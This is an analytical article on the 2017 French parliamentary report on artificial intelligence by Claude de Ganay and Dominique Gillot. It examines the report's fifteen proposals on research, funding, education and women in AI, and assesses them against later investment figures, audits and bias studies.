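# Dominique Gillot and the 2017 French parliamentary report on artificial intelligence: research, education and public debate

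## How the report was made and how it judged France's position

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence") is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot. An office of the French Parliament adopted it unanimously on 14 March 2017. De Ganay represented the Loiret in the National Assembly as a member of Les Républicains, the main party of the right, and Gillot was a Socialist senator for the Val-d'Oise. They described the technology, compared French research with that of the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and made fifteen non-binding proposals.

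The report matters partly because it came early. Before starting work, its two rapporteurs looked for a public document that took stock of AI, its opportunities and its risks. The nearest they found was European work on the law of robots. The government announced a national AI strategy in March 2018, a year after their report, following a report to the prime minister by Cédric Villani.

### The Office and the inquiry

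A 1983 law created the parliamentary office for the evaluation of scientific and technological choices (OPECST, "the Office"). Its members are deputies and senators, who explain complicated scientific questions to Parliament before it has to legislate on them. The Office can study a subject only when another part of Parliament asks it to. The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for a study of AI on 29 February 2016, about two weeks before the program AlphaGo completed its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. On 18 May, the Office appointed two of its members, de Ganay and Gillot, as rapporteurs to investigate the subject and write the report.

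Gillot was already interested in the subject. She chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, which advises the ministers for culture and research, and she had come across AI at a conference of university presidents in 2015. The two rapporteurs wrote that they wanted to spread scientific knowledge as well as advise legislators.

The rapporteurs had a little more than six months, because the Office heard their feasibility study only at the end of June 2016 and Parliament stopped work for the elections at the end of February 2017. They interviewed researchers in Paris and travelled to Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Belgium. On 19 January 2017 they held a day of public hearings at the Senate. About 97,000 people watched live on Facebook, which the rapporteurs said was a record for the Senate.

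The short schedule also determined the report's scope. From a list of nine possible subjects, the rapporteurs kept public research, private research, and the ethical, legal and educational questions. They left out defence because its regulation is largely international and military secrecy would have kept them from learning much. They set medicine aside because they thought it deserved its own report, though they used medical examples. They gave industry and finance lower priority because they thought the Office had less to add there. That last choice fits poorly with their argument about France's position, much of which depends on money.

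Both rapporteurs are responsible for the text except where it names one of them, so identifying Gillot's own views takes some care. They split the presentation at the adoption meeting. Gillot explained the history and workings of the technology, later discussed biased data and superintelligence (an AI that would far exceed people at almost all intellectual tasks), and introduced Proposals 1 to 5. De Ganay presented the state of research, including France's place in it, and Proposals 6 to 15. Gillot's most distinctive contributions to the report's assessment of France are two reservations that appear under her name.

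The rapporteurs declared one disagreement. Gillot suggested considering social contributions on machines that replace workers. De Ganay opposed any such levy, and added that Gillot was raising a subject for reflection and not proposing a tax.

Bruno Sido, the Office's first vice-president, told the rapporteurs that he accepted every proposal except the fifth, on jobs and training, which he thought outside the Office's business. He then questioned the eleventh as well. The members still voted unanimously for the report, subject to drafting corrections. The rapporteurs continued to add to it after the vote, and the published version cites two surveys from April 2017, a month later.

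### The fifteen proposals

The three adjectives in the report's title organise its proposals. In the April 2017 English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot wrote that "controlled" means AI should be as safe, transparent and fair as possible. "Useful" means it should respect humanist values and benefit the general public. "Demystified" reflects their claim that resistance to AI comes largely from unfounded alarm and poor understanding.

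| Aim | No. | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1 | Avoid heavy legal constraints on AI research; prefer European or international rules to national ones |
| | 2 | Favour safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots, and write a charter for them |
| | 3 | Teach the ethics of AI and robotics in specialised university courses |
| | 4 | Give a national ethics institute the task of leading public debate |
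| | 5 | Help workers through changes in the job market with ambitious continuing training |
| Useful | 6 | Restore basic research and strengthen public research relative to private, while encouraging the two to cooperate |
| | 7 | Encourage European champions and keep supporting small specialised firms |
| | 8 | Steer research investment towards socially useful discoveries |
| | 9 | Widen AI teaching in higher education and create at least one international centre of excellence in France |
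| | 10 | Organise the French research community through prize competitions, for example on large labelled databases |
| | 11 | Take better account of diversity and of women's place in AI research |
| Demystified | 12 | Teach computing, with some AI and robotics, in primary and secondary schools |
| | 13 | Inform the public through campaigns, an international trade fair and educational television |
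| | 14 | Inform the public about the practical consequences of AI and robots |
| | 15 | Watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI |

In the table, "basic research" means research that seeks understanding rather than a product. A "labelled database" is a collection of data in which each item is marked with the right answer, so that a program can learn from it. For example, each photograph might be marked with the names of the objects it shows.

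### The diagnosis

The rapporteurs started with private companies, most of them American, which led AI research in 2017. They led even in basic research, where one might have expected universities to be ahead.

Machine learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, fits a program to examples instead of relying on rules written by people, and it needs enormous numbers of examples. The large internet companies receive them continuously from their own users, and the rapporteurs thought this advantage would be hard to overcome. These companies also hired professors. De Ganay and Gillot listed Yann LeCun at Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li at Google, and Andrew Ng, who had moved from Google to the Chinese search company Baidu. The firms also published some of their results and gave away some of their software. Developers all over the world used the software, which gave the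 companies a pool of outside experts who helped improve their algorithms at little cost. Some of the French researchers who had joined such firms refused to meet the rapporteurs.

Their evidence on China is thinner, since they did not travel there and relied on the French embassy's science service. They reported that China had led the world for three years in publications on deep learning, which is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. The Chinese five-year plan named fifteen large projects, four of which concerned AI indirectly: brain research, big data, smart networks, and smart manufacturing with robotics. These four were to receive 100 billion yuan over three years, about 14 billion dollars at the time. The sum was therefore not an AI budget, though de Ganay left out the word "indirectly" when he gave the figure to the Office.

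The rapporteurs cited a Baidu program as a sign of quality. It described 100,000 images with 95.42% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for Google's, but a difference of about a fifth of a percentage point is too small to show much. They concluded only that Chinese firms could come to dominate.

The rapporteurs believed France had real but underrated strengths in AI. The government's provisional figures for France IA, the AI plan it launched in January 2017, listed 230 public research teams, 50 of them in the Paris region, and about 5,300 researchers. The number of researchers varies considerably depending on whether social scientists who study AI are included. The main public employers included Inria, the national institute for computer science research, and the CNRS, the general national research organisation. The rapporteurs credited French mathematics with 13 Fields Medals, against 14 for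 the United States. Facebook had chosen Paris over London for an AI laboratory in 2015. In San Francisco, people asked the rapporteurs to have France train more students so that Silicon Valley could hire them.

Some of the praise came from interested parties. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had opened the Paris laboratory, called the French community of AI researchers one of the strongest in the world. The rapporteurs pointed out that Paul Strachman, who called France one of the most "vibrant" places for AI, was an investor in the field speaking at a conference he had organised himself.

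The count of 240 AI start-ups needs even more caution. De Ganay told the Office that France had 240, but the body of the report gives the same number without specifying a country. The examples that follow include a British and a Russian firm, and they list Intuitive Surgical, a Californian maker of surgical robots, under France, so it is unclear how many of the 240 were French.

The rapporteurs contrasted these assets with the loss of people. According to the text of the report, Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the École normale supérieure (ENS), the elite Paris college that trains many French researchers, told them that for several years "almost all" graduates of its specialised master's courses had left France as soon as they finished. In the minutes of the adoption meeting, de Ganay says "all" of them left. Both versions rest on one professor's remark about one institution, made at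 a hearing, and no count of departures accompanies it. The remark supports the claim that the best-trained students were in demand abroad, but it does not show the size of the loss for the country.

France also lost firms to foreign buyers. The rapporteurs' main example was Aldebaran, the French maker of the robots Nao and Pepper, which the Japanese group SoftBank acquired. They wanted start-ups to be able to grow without an American, Chinese or Japanese giant buying them as soon as they looked viable.

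Those who stayed in France were poorly organised. The French association for AI, a learned society, had about 300 members, and the rapporteurs considered it rather inward-looking. The Paris Machine Learning Meetup, a series of informal evening gatherings, had 5,205 members. The community was forming outside the institutions, which made it harder for public authorities to work with it and for outsiders to see it.

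In the report's most concrete comparison, about thirty French AI start-ups raised 108 million dollars between January 2014 and mid-October 2016, while eight British ones raised 900 million. That is an average of roughly 3.6 million dollars per French firm and 112 million per British firm, a ratio of about 31 to 1. The averages exaggerate the gap, because one or two very large deals can account for most of the money raised by only eight firms, and these eight may have been Britain's biggest. The totals are a safer guide, and Britain's was about eight times France's. If the French list was complete, the real lead was larger, since other British start-ups presumably raised money too. The figures came from Strachman's data by way of the news site VentureBeat. The rapporteurs concluded that London was clearly ahead of Paris. They also thought France was well ahead of the rest of Europe, but gave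 no numbers to support this.

The first of Gillot's two reservations concerned salaries. She agreed that pay was much higher in San Francisco than in Paris, but said that the cost of living was too, and that transport, health care, schools for one's children, and intellectual and cultural life all favoured Paris. This is a fair point about a family choosing where to settle, but it has less force for a 24-year-old graduate. If Mallat was right, most of his students had made the comparison and left.

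Her second reservation was that the available data were out of date, because published articles could not keep up with the new start-ups appearing every day. She may well have been right that there were more firms than the data showed, but new companies have usually raised very little, so a fuller count would have done little to close a gap of 800 million dollars. She also said that someone would have to study how long these firms lasted.

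In their French summary, the rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, concluded that France's strengths were underestimated and that a risk of *décrochage*, or losing contact with the group ahead, was appearing. Elsewhere they named that group as the United States, China and the United Kingdom. They set no threshold for judging later whether France had fallen behind.

Fabienne Keller, a member of the Office, remarked that China was a continent with a considerable number of AI researchers, while most of the proposals concerned France alone. Gillot agreed that Europe was the right level, but she had found the European Commission's staff less well informed than the rapporteurs. Delphine Bataille, another member, asked how France compared in public investment, particularly in computing power, but neither rapporteur gave a figure.

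### The warning against the figures for 2025

The comparison is easier to make nine years later. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers all four countries, with one gap for China.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 (billion dollars) | 285.9 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
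| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 (billion dollars) | 757.3 | 131.8 | 34.1 | 15.6 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 172 | 84 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 (monthly average) | 26.0 | no data | 5.17 | 0.08 |

The warning about investment has come partly true. British companies attracted about 2.5 times as much private investment as French ones from 2013 to 2024, but only 1.4 times as much in 2025, when France ranked fourth in the world, just ahead of Canada. The gap with the United States widened. American companies attracted about 42 times as much as French ones from 2013 to 2024, and 66 times as much in 2025. One or two very large deals can distort a single year's figures, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but such deals can't account for so large a change in the gap with the United States.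 France also had only half as many newly funded companies as Britain.

The table understates China's lead over France. Private investors put less than three times as much into Chinese AI companies as into French ones in 2025, but Stanford HAI warned that these totals omit the Chinese state's investment funds, which placed an estimated 184 billion dollars in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI estimated French public contracts for AI at 320 million dollars for 2013 to 2024, compared with 505 million in Germany and 1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures are a partial and uncomfortable answer to Bataille's question.

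The contrast is starker in the number of models. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen by hand for technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI found one French model on it for 2025, compared with 50 American and 30 Chinese. Because the list is selective, one model more or fewer for France would mean nothing, but a ratio of 50 to 1 is meaningful. Britain also had just one, although its companies had raised more than twice as much private capital as France's since 2013. De Ganay and Gillot had held Britain up as the example to catch on funding, but it did no better than France on this measure, and both countries appear to have fallen behind the United States and China.

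The rapporteurs were right about those two leaders, the United States and China. The best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). China also produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications, so the dominance that the rapporteurs had called potential now exists, at least in publications.

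The movement of researchers fits their account least well. Stanford HAI reported the monthly net flow of leading AI authors and inventors into each country, as a twelve-month average. France's 0.08 a month means a net gain of about one person over the whole of 2025, compared with a net loss of about 29 for Germany and a net gain of about 62 for the United Kingdom. Even the American net gain had fallen to 26 a month, from a peak of nearly 325 in 2022.

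So France was not losing established researchers on balance in 2025. This does not refute Mallat, because the measure tracks people who have already published or invented something, while he was talking about new graduates. A balance near zero can also hide many departures offset by as many arrivals. France had relatively few such authors and inventors, with 18,820, or 27.5 for every 100,000 inhabitants, about half the density of Britain or Germany. That is hard to reconcile with the view that France was rich in AI talent and that its main difficulty was keeping it.

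The rapporteurs' word *décrochage* still appears in French debate. Atlantico's *La France peut encore rattraper son retard en matière d’IA* (2026) described France as trying to avoid a definitive *décrochage* through heavy investment in computing infrastructure, under a plan called Prométhée, and through the alliances of Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. Bataille's question in 2017 had also covered computing power. The United States now has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. On 3 December 2026, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported, President Emmanuel Macron again called for faster investment to keep up with the United States and China, this time from Europe as a whole.

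## Proposals on research funding, coordination and links with industry

De Ganay and Gillot had described a gap that was largely about money, but they did not estimate the cost of closing it. The closest their proposals come to a budget is an estimate from Bertrand Braunschweig, who ran Inria's centre at Saclay, near Paris. He thought AI research needed about 100 million euros a year for ten years, public and private money combined. The Chinese programme they had cited came to roughly 13 billion euros over three years at early 2017 exchange rates, or more than 4 billion a year. That is over forty times Braunschweig's figure, but the ratio is a poor guide to how far France was behind, because the Chinese programme was not for AI alone and China's economy was much larger. The rapporteurs had no second estimate to compare with Braunschweig's, and his institute stood to receive some of the money.

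### Basic research

The rapporteurs' main argument for Proposal 6, in the Assemblée nationale edition of their report, was that only basic research could make algorithms explainable and deal with bias in data. The argument is stronger for explainability than for bias. A deep-learning program reaches its answer through a very large number of numerical weights, and in 2017 nobody knew how to read the reasons for a decision from them. Bias in data often has a simpler cause, such as too few examples of some groups of people. Engineers can collect better examples and check the results group by group without waiting for a scientific advance. The rapporteurs had also found that private companies led even in basic research, so the need for such research did not by itself justify public funding.

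The rapporteurs wanted the state to fund projects for longer than the usual three to five years. One of their models was the Todai Robot, a ten-year Japanese project to build a program that could pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo. The program had just failed for the fourth year running. Such failures don't discredit long-term research, but the rapporteurs gave no rule for deciding when a ten-year project should stop.

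They also opposed funding perception, vision, decision-making, machine learning and robotics separately. They were worried to hear that the state's investment office, the public investment bank Bpifrance and France IA might steer the next round of public investment that way. They preferred large national projects that would make teams from different specialities work together.

### Fifty sub-fields and a centre of excellence

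A government chart divided AI into about fifty sub-fields. According to the rapporteurs, researchers in some of these ignored one another, although AI drew on mathematics, linguistics, psychology, neurobiology and, increasingly, sociology. Braunschweig told the rapporteurs that AI needed people with two or even three specialities.

Gérard Sabah, a member of the Académie des technologies, criticised the structure of French research. He said that only doctoral students and CNRS researchers could work on AI full time, and that the CNRS researchers were often swamped by administration. Doctoral students had three years at most, and the luckier ones then became lecturers with many other duties, so long projects were hard to develop. He added that researchers who crossed disciplines found it harder to build an academic career. The rapporteurs largely agreed. They thought the CNRS gave AI too small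 a place in its organisation, and they wanted evaluators to give researchers credit for crossing disciplines and working with companies.

Gillot called the complaint about administration contested and often repeated, and said that it needed proper evaluation. Her caution was reasonable, since Sabah's statement contains no figures on how researchers spent their time. But the report therefore took no firm position on a cause that Sabah considered important, and neither rapporteur proposed a study to settle the matter.

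The rapporteurs' main example of work across disciplines was the Human Brain Project, which they had visited in Switzerland. More than 90 institutes took part in this European programme, which had an estimated cost of 1.19 billion euros and aimed to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer by 2024. The rapporteurs noted that 130 scientists had signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its management, cost and lack of realism. The project ended in 2023 without achieving the simulation.

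The research half of Proposal 9 called for at least one international and interdisciplinary centre of excellence in France, and perhaps two or three. The rapporteurs suggested building on Inria, the ENS, the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse and the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools, and said a centre could be spread across several sites. If the state would not create one, they wanted it at least to connect the existing institutes in networks. This flexibility made the proposal easy to accept and also easy to weaken, because existing institutes can call themselves a network without changing much about how they work.

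### Companies, champions and the law

Proposal 6 also encouraged public and private researchers to cooperate. The rapporteurs quoted an objection from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a Paris computer scientist. He granted that thirty years of joint projects between universities and industry had done some good, but thought they now produced expensive, conventional research. Applications, especially for European money, had become so bureaucratic that teams hired specialist firms to prepare them. Funders accepted fewer than 8% of projects, and only 2% under some schemes. Ganascia added that nobody seriously evaluated the results, so the funders learned nothing from them.

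He wanted lighter agreements between one company team and one public laboratory. He also praised the CIFRE scheme, in which a company employs a doctoral student with a state subsidy. These arrangements would save time, but they depend on finding a company that wants the results, so they suit applied work better than the basic research the rapporteurs hoped to restore.

Proposal 7 recommended creating European industrial champions on the model of Airbus, while continuing to support small specialised firms. The rapporteurs recognised that creating such champions might require looser European merger rules. They cited Quaero, a project to develop tools for a European search engine, as a warning. By their account, France conceived it in 2004, launched it with German support in 2008 and abandoned it in 2013. Quaero was meant to let people search images, sound and video by their content, but Google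 kept its near monopoly.

The rapporteurs advised against repeating Quaero's errors but never said what they were. This is a serious omission, because Quaero had some of the features that the rapporteurs admired in Airbus, including government backing and partners in more than one country. Their markets, however, were very different. Airbus sells expensive aircraft to a limited number of airlines, while a search engine has to attract millions of people who already use Google for free. Much of the AI industry in 2017 looked more like the search market than the aircraft market.

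In the same proposal, the rapporteurs wrote that North American and Chinese multinationals were plundering researchers from French laboratories. They wanted the state to consider ways to protect laboratories and start-ups, but did not specify any.

Proposal 8 would have directed research investment towards health, disability, care for dependent people, civil infrastructure and disaster management. The rapporteurs wrote that applied AI research should not be limited to high-frequency trading, and admitted that this was a caricature. They set no criteria for social usefulness and made nobody responsible for judging it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with their defence of basic research, whose uses are hard to predict.

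Proposal 1 opposed heavy legal constraints on AI research, especially national ones. The rapporteurs feared a broad use of the precautionary principle, under which authorities may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. But most of their practical reasons applied mainly to companies that sell AI products. They wrote that strict rules would raise the costs of compliance and of bringing AI to market, and would make the industry less profitable. Someone could support strict rules for products and still want researchers to be free, but the rapporteurs did not separate the two questions. They accepted that the law would have to adapt to new risks, but did not say which risks would justify changing it.

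### Prizes and labelled databases

Proposal 10 was meant to organise the scattered French AI community through competition. At the headquarters of DARPA, the US defence research agency, the rapporteurs had seen a cybersecurity project in which teams competed for prizes. They suggested that the French state work with the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which funds research projects, to offer national prizes in AI.

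Contestants might work on large labelled databases in health, employment or the French language. The organisers keep some of the right answers secret and count how many each program finds, which is a clear and inexpensive way to rank the entries. The rapporteurs named bodies that could help, including the national health insurance fund, the Paris hospitals, the national library and the public employment agency. Yves Caseau, who led the AI working group of the Académie des technologies, said that his group's first recommendation had also been to collect large French data sets.

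The databases were the harder part of the proposal because someone has to label the items and persuade their owners to share them. The rapporteurs required health data to be anonymous, but deleting names is not enough, since a few dates and diagnoses can identify a patient. Prizes favour problems with measurable answers and short deadlines, so they could not replace the long projects of Proposal 6.

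### From France IA to the national strategy

The government launched France IA two months before the Office voted on the report, so it cannot be a result of the report. The rapporteurs called it an important step in mobilising French researchers. After Emmanuel Macron won the presidency in May 2017, the new government asked Villani, a mathematician and deputy in Macron's party, for another report. The national strategy that followed in March 2018 had four aims: research and advanced training, open data, help for the sectors AI would affect most, and ethics.

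Villani named de Ganay and Gillot's report among his sources, so his team knew of it. This is the only evidence of the report's influence. Others, including Caseau's group, were making similar recommendations in 2017, so a later measure that resembles one of the report's fifteen proposals may not have come from it.

The fullest account of what the state did next is the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The Cour des comptes is France's national audit court. Its figures for the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, are in millions of euros:

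| Area | Planned | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The amounts are approximate because officials had great difficulty reconstructing them, and the auditors could not find a reliable figure for private contributions. Even so, the state committed about 118 million euros a year to research, more than Braunschweig had requested from public and private funders combined. The priority given to research is the clearest match with the 2017 proposals.

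In November 2021, the government announced 1.5 billion euros of state money for the second phase. It later cut the programme to 1.06 billion euros, and had paid out only 289 million by the end of June 2025.

### Institutes, coordination and computing

The rapporteurs had suggested one to three centres with international standing, but the state created more. In 2019 an international jury chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with 150 research chairs between them. The network has since grown to nine "IA Clusters", including the original four, with 20 to 75 million euros each. Spreading the money this widely brings in more universities, but it moves further from the rapporteurs' proposal.

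The length of the funding went against Proposal 6. The first institutes received money for four years, which the Cour des comptes judged too short. The government planned to fund the clusters for seven years, then cut the term to five and the budget from 450 to 360 million euros. It committed the first of that money only in November 2024, three years after the announcement. Most of the money pays for temporary posts, so universities cannot rely on it to hire permanent professors. The auditors recommended moving away from repeated calls for projects, which they thought could fragment research further. Ganascia had made a related complaint eight years earlier.

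Companies were more willing to contribute than expected. The government required private co-funding of at least 20%, and at least six of the nine clusters obtained 33% or more. The co-funders include Facebook's French subsidiary and Huawei. The rapporteurs had accused foreign multinationals of this kind of taking researchers.

Coordination has improved in places. In 2021 the CNRS created a centre for AI and science, which partly addresses the criticism of its organisation. A separate €73 million programme supports nine projects with more than 50 teams, on subjects such as trustworthy AI and its mathematical foundations, and is close to the basic research that the rapporteurs wanted. Its planners consulted scientists widely from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, but did not make generative AI, which produces text or images, a priority.

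The wider system has changed less. The auditors told the Assemblée nationale's finance committee that universities and national research organisations still had separate strategies, often unconnected to any national plan. The national research strategy had lapsed five years earlier, and the government had not renewed it, although the law required it to.

Proposal 7 had mentioned easier access to supercomputers, and in 2019 the state opened one, Jean Zay, at Saclay. It had a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second, compared with 200 petaflops for Summit, an American machine of the time. After several extensions, Jean Zay reached 126 petaflops. Researchers who publish their work openly can use it for little or nothing. According to the Cour des comptes, demand is more than five times what it can supply.

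### Health data, competitions and Mistral AI

The labelled databases fared worse. In 2019 the state set up the Health Data Hub, a national platform to collect health records for research, at a cost of about 80 million euros. It stored the data on an American company's cloud servers. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court said it could not fully rule out a request for access by American intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but missed the deadline. In January 2022 it stopped seeking the data protection authority's permission to copy the main health database because it expected a refusal.

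Researchers who want these records need case-by-case authorisation, and the whole procedure can take more than six months. European data protection law was meant to abolish most prior authorisations in 2018, but France kept them for health research. This is the kind of national constraint on research that the rapporteurs warned against in Proposal 1. It also protects patients, which makes it a harder case than their general argument allowed for. Hospitals have built their own data collections with 75 million euros of public money. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reported that in November 2026 the auditors recognised progress there but still found the protection from foreign control incomplete.

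A series of about a dozen "AI challenges", in which companies and public bodies set problems for developers, most closely resembled the competitions in Proposal 10. The economy ministry found that the sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust. Two larger "grand challenges", on medical diagnosis and on certifying AI systems, came closer to the social usefulness sought in Proposal 8. The medical one financed 17 projects, with mixed results. Both grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left.

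France did get a champion in Mistral AI, its best-known AI company, but Mistral began in 2023 as a private start-up rather than a group of companies like Airbus. Publicly supported researchers had earlier built Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3 of the same period. No group of companies formed to turn Bloom into a product like ChatGPT, and the Cour des comptes blamed weak governance of the project. Mistral's founders had worked and trained at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose laboratories had also drawn researchers away from public institutes. Two of the founders had worked in the Paris laboratory that Facebook opened in 2015.

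The company's independence is disputed. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government in July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin objected that its main investors were not European. He did not mention ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, which became the company's largest shareholder in September 2025.

### The auditors' verdict

The Cour des comptes concluded in 2023 that the priority given to research had saved France from *décrochage*, the danger de Ganay and Gillot had named. This is hard to establish without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In 2025 the auditors cited France's rise from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index within a year. A country's research does not change that much in twelve months, so the jump is probably due in good part to how the index works. The growth in institutes, doctoral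 posts and computing power is firmer evidence of what the strategy achieved.

Nearly half of the projects supported by France 2030, the 54-billion-euro investment plan that financed the second phase, would have gone ahead without public aid, according to the latest evaluation, reported in Journal du Net's *La Cour des comptes pointe l'efficacité limitée du plan France 2030* (2026). That figure covers every sector. The share is probably lower for university research than for company projects, because university research has fewer other sources of money.

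The state is nevertheless spending again. In June, Ouazi (2026) reported in *Intelligence artificielle* that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had announced 655 million euros for AI. According to Valentin, the post of national AI coordinator was vacant for eight months, until March 2026. The government had begun the second phase and the third, which Macron announced in February 2025, without fully evaluating what came before.

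## Proposals on training and on women in AI research

Four of de Ganay and Gillot's fifteen proposals deal with training, from primary school to working life, and Proposal 11 concerns the small number of women and minorities in AI research. Training had a smaller place in the first phase of the later national strategy, when the state committed none of the money planned for higher education outside doctorates.

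### From school to working life

In 2017 computing was mostly an optional subject in French schools. At the lycée, the upper secondary school for ages 15 to 18 or so, pupils in the scientific stream could specialise in it and others could take an optional course. De Ganay and Gillot wrote in the Assemblée nationale edition of their report that this was not enough, that the courses did not always include AI or robotics, and that the gap urgently needed to be remedied. Proposal 12 was conditional on stronger mathematics alongside any computing and on training for teachers. When De Ganay presented the proposal to the Office, he said only that schools should go a little further than they already did.

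The condition about teachers was hard to meet. A 2015 government plan offered teachers in the collège, the lower secondary school, three days of digital training a year. The training covered using digital tools in lessons and teaching pupils to handle online information, but it did not prepare teachers to explain how a program learns from examples. The rapporteurs did not estimate how many computing teachers the country needed or how many hours of teaching pupils should have.

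Proposal 9 built on universities' existing 138 courses a year in AI or related techniques and 16 master's degrees more or less specialised in it. The rapporteurs expected a considerable need for AI skills and wanted both long programmes and shorter, more vocational ones. They set no target for the number of graduates. A year later, at a parliamentary hearing on women in science, Villani said the field needed two or three times as many researchers and engineers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2018). More places would help France less if graduates kept leaving, as Mallat had described.

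Proposal 3 would have given students of algorithms, AI and robotics some training in ethics. The rapporteurs wanted workshops, debates and role-play, and warned against a theory module that students pass after a course of lectures. They were less clear about who would receive the training. The proposal's title covers only "certain" specialised courses, but in the text below it they wanted universities to offer the training systematically.

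An American experiment gives some idea of what such teaching can achieve. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on an intensive university course, write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from the details on a job application. One group had data from a representative sample, and the rest had data from a skewed one. Some of those with skewed data also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and others received both the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample.

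The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. This fits the rapporteurs' distrust of teaching that students merely read or listen to, but the experiment did not include workshops, so it does not show that they work better.

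Proposal 5 was for people already in work. The rapporteurs had found forecasts that automation would eliminate from 9% to 47% of jobs. A French advisory body on employment thought fewer than 10% of existing jobs were under threat, but that half could change significantly. The rapporteurs therefore wanted companies to send their employees on training courses more regularly, for example every five years, and during working hours. They also expected new occupations to appear, such as training and evaluating AI systems.

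Training in working hours has the advantage of reaching people who have no free evenings, but five years is a long interval between courses. An employee trained in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November, would not be due for another course until 2027. The rapporteurs did not estimate the cost.

### A mostly male field

De Ganay and Gillot said it was obvious that men did most AI and robotics research, and called the imbalance extreme and undesirable. Their figures covered related fields rather than AI research. Women held 28% of jobs in the French digital sector, compared with 48% in the rest of the economy. Many of the women in the digital sector had secretarial jobs, and few were technicians, programmers or engineers. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament who had written a report on robots, estimated that about 90% of programmers and developers were men. The rapporteurs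 also noted that there were too few people from minorities, but gave no figures for them.

Later estimates support them. Villani told the 2018 hearing that women made up 33% of the digital workforce, but only 10% to 12% once support jobs were left out. *La place des femmes dans l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Darcos, Lavarde and colleagues, 2024) reports that women were 12% of AI researchers worldwide and 18% of computer engineers in France. These percentages cover different groups, so they can't show whether women's representation has improved since 2017.

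When the rapporteurs raised the shortage of women in AI research during their inquiry, they were told that the same was true of computing and the sciences in general. They answered that this did not justify the situation. It does help explain it, because AI laboratories recruit from computing and science courses that few women take, but it is no reason for a laboratory or university to leave its own recruitment unchanged.

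Proposal 11 is nevertheless one of the weakest of the fifteen. The rapporteurs set no target, budget or deadline. They suggested that private companies could contribute, and pointed to a government plan for more women in digital jobs, signed with about fifteen organisations on 31 January 2017. The Office voted six weeks later, too early to know whether the plan worked. The rapporteurs also mentioned that Gillot's national council for scientific culture was working on the question.

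### Diversity and bias

The rapporteurs supported Proposal 11 mainly by arguing that people in computing would be more alert to bias in algorithms and data if they came from more varied backgrounds. Delvaux went further and thought male dominance itself created bias in how programs were designed and results interpreted. In *No computation without representation*, Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) likewise argued that a lack of diverse perspectives caused some of the unfair treatment of under-represented groups in data, and that computing should make diversity a core priority.

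Gillot told the Office that the problem of bias lay more in the data than in the algorithms, and that bias entered before the program processed anything. If she was right, a more varied team would reduce bias only if its members chose the data differently or noticed faults in it that others miss.

The experiment with 400 engineers tested part of this. Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, as Gillot had said. They found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs than other engineers. However, two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging predictions from a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those from two men.

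This result supports mixed teams, but for a different reason than the rapporteurs gave. The gain came from errors that partly cancelled out, which did not require women to be more vigilant than men. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to settle much about those groups. The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so nobody had the chance to look at a colleague's data and object.

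For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes conducted 25 interviews with staff from four AI teams at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The staff said diverse colleagues helped to spot bias and question assumptions about users. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also treated limited diversity among developers as a warning sign. Both studies show what developers believe about their teams. Neither compared the programs of mixed and uniform teams, and people may credit diversity with successes that had other causes.

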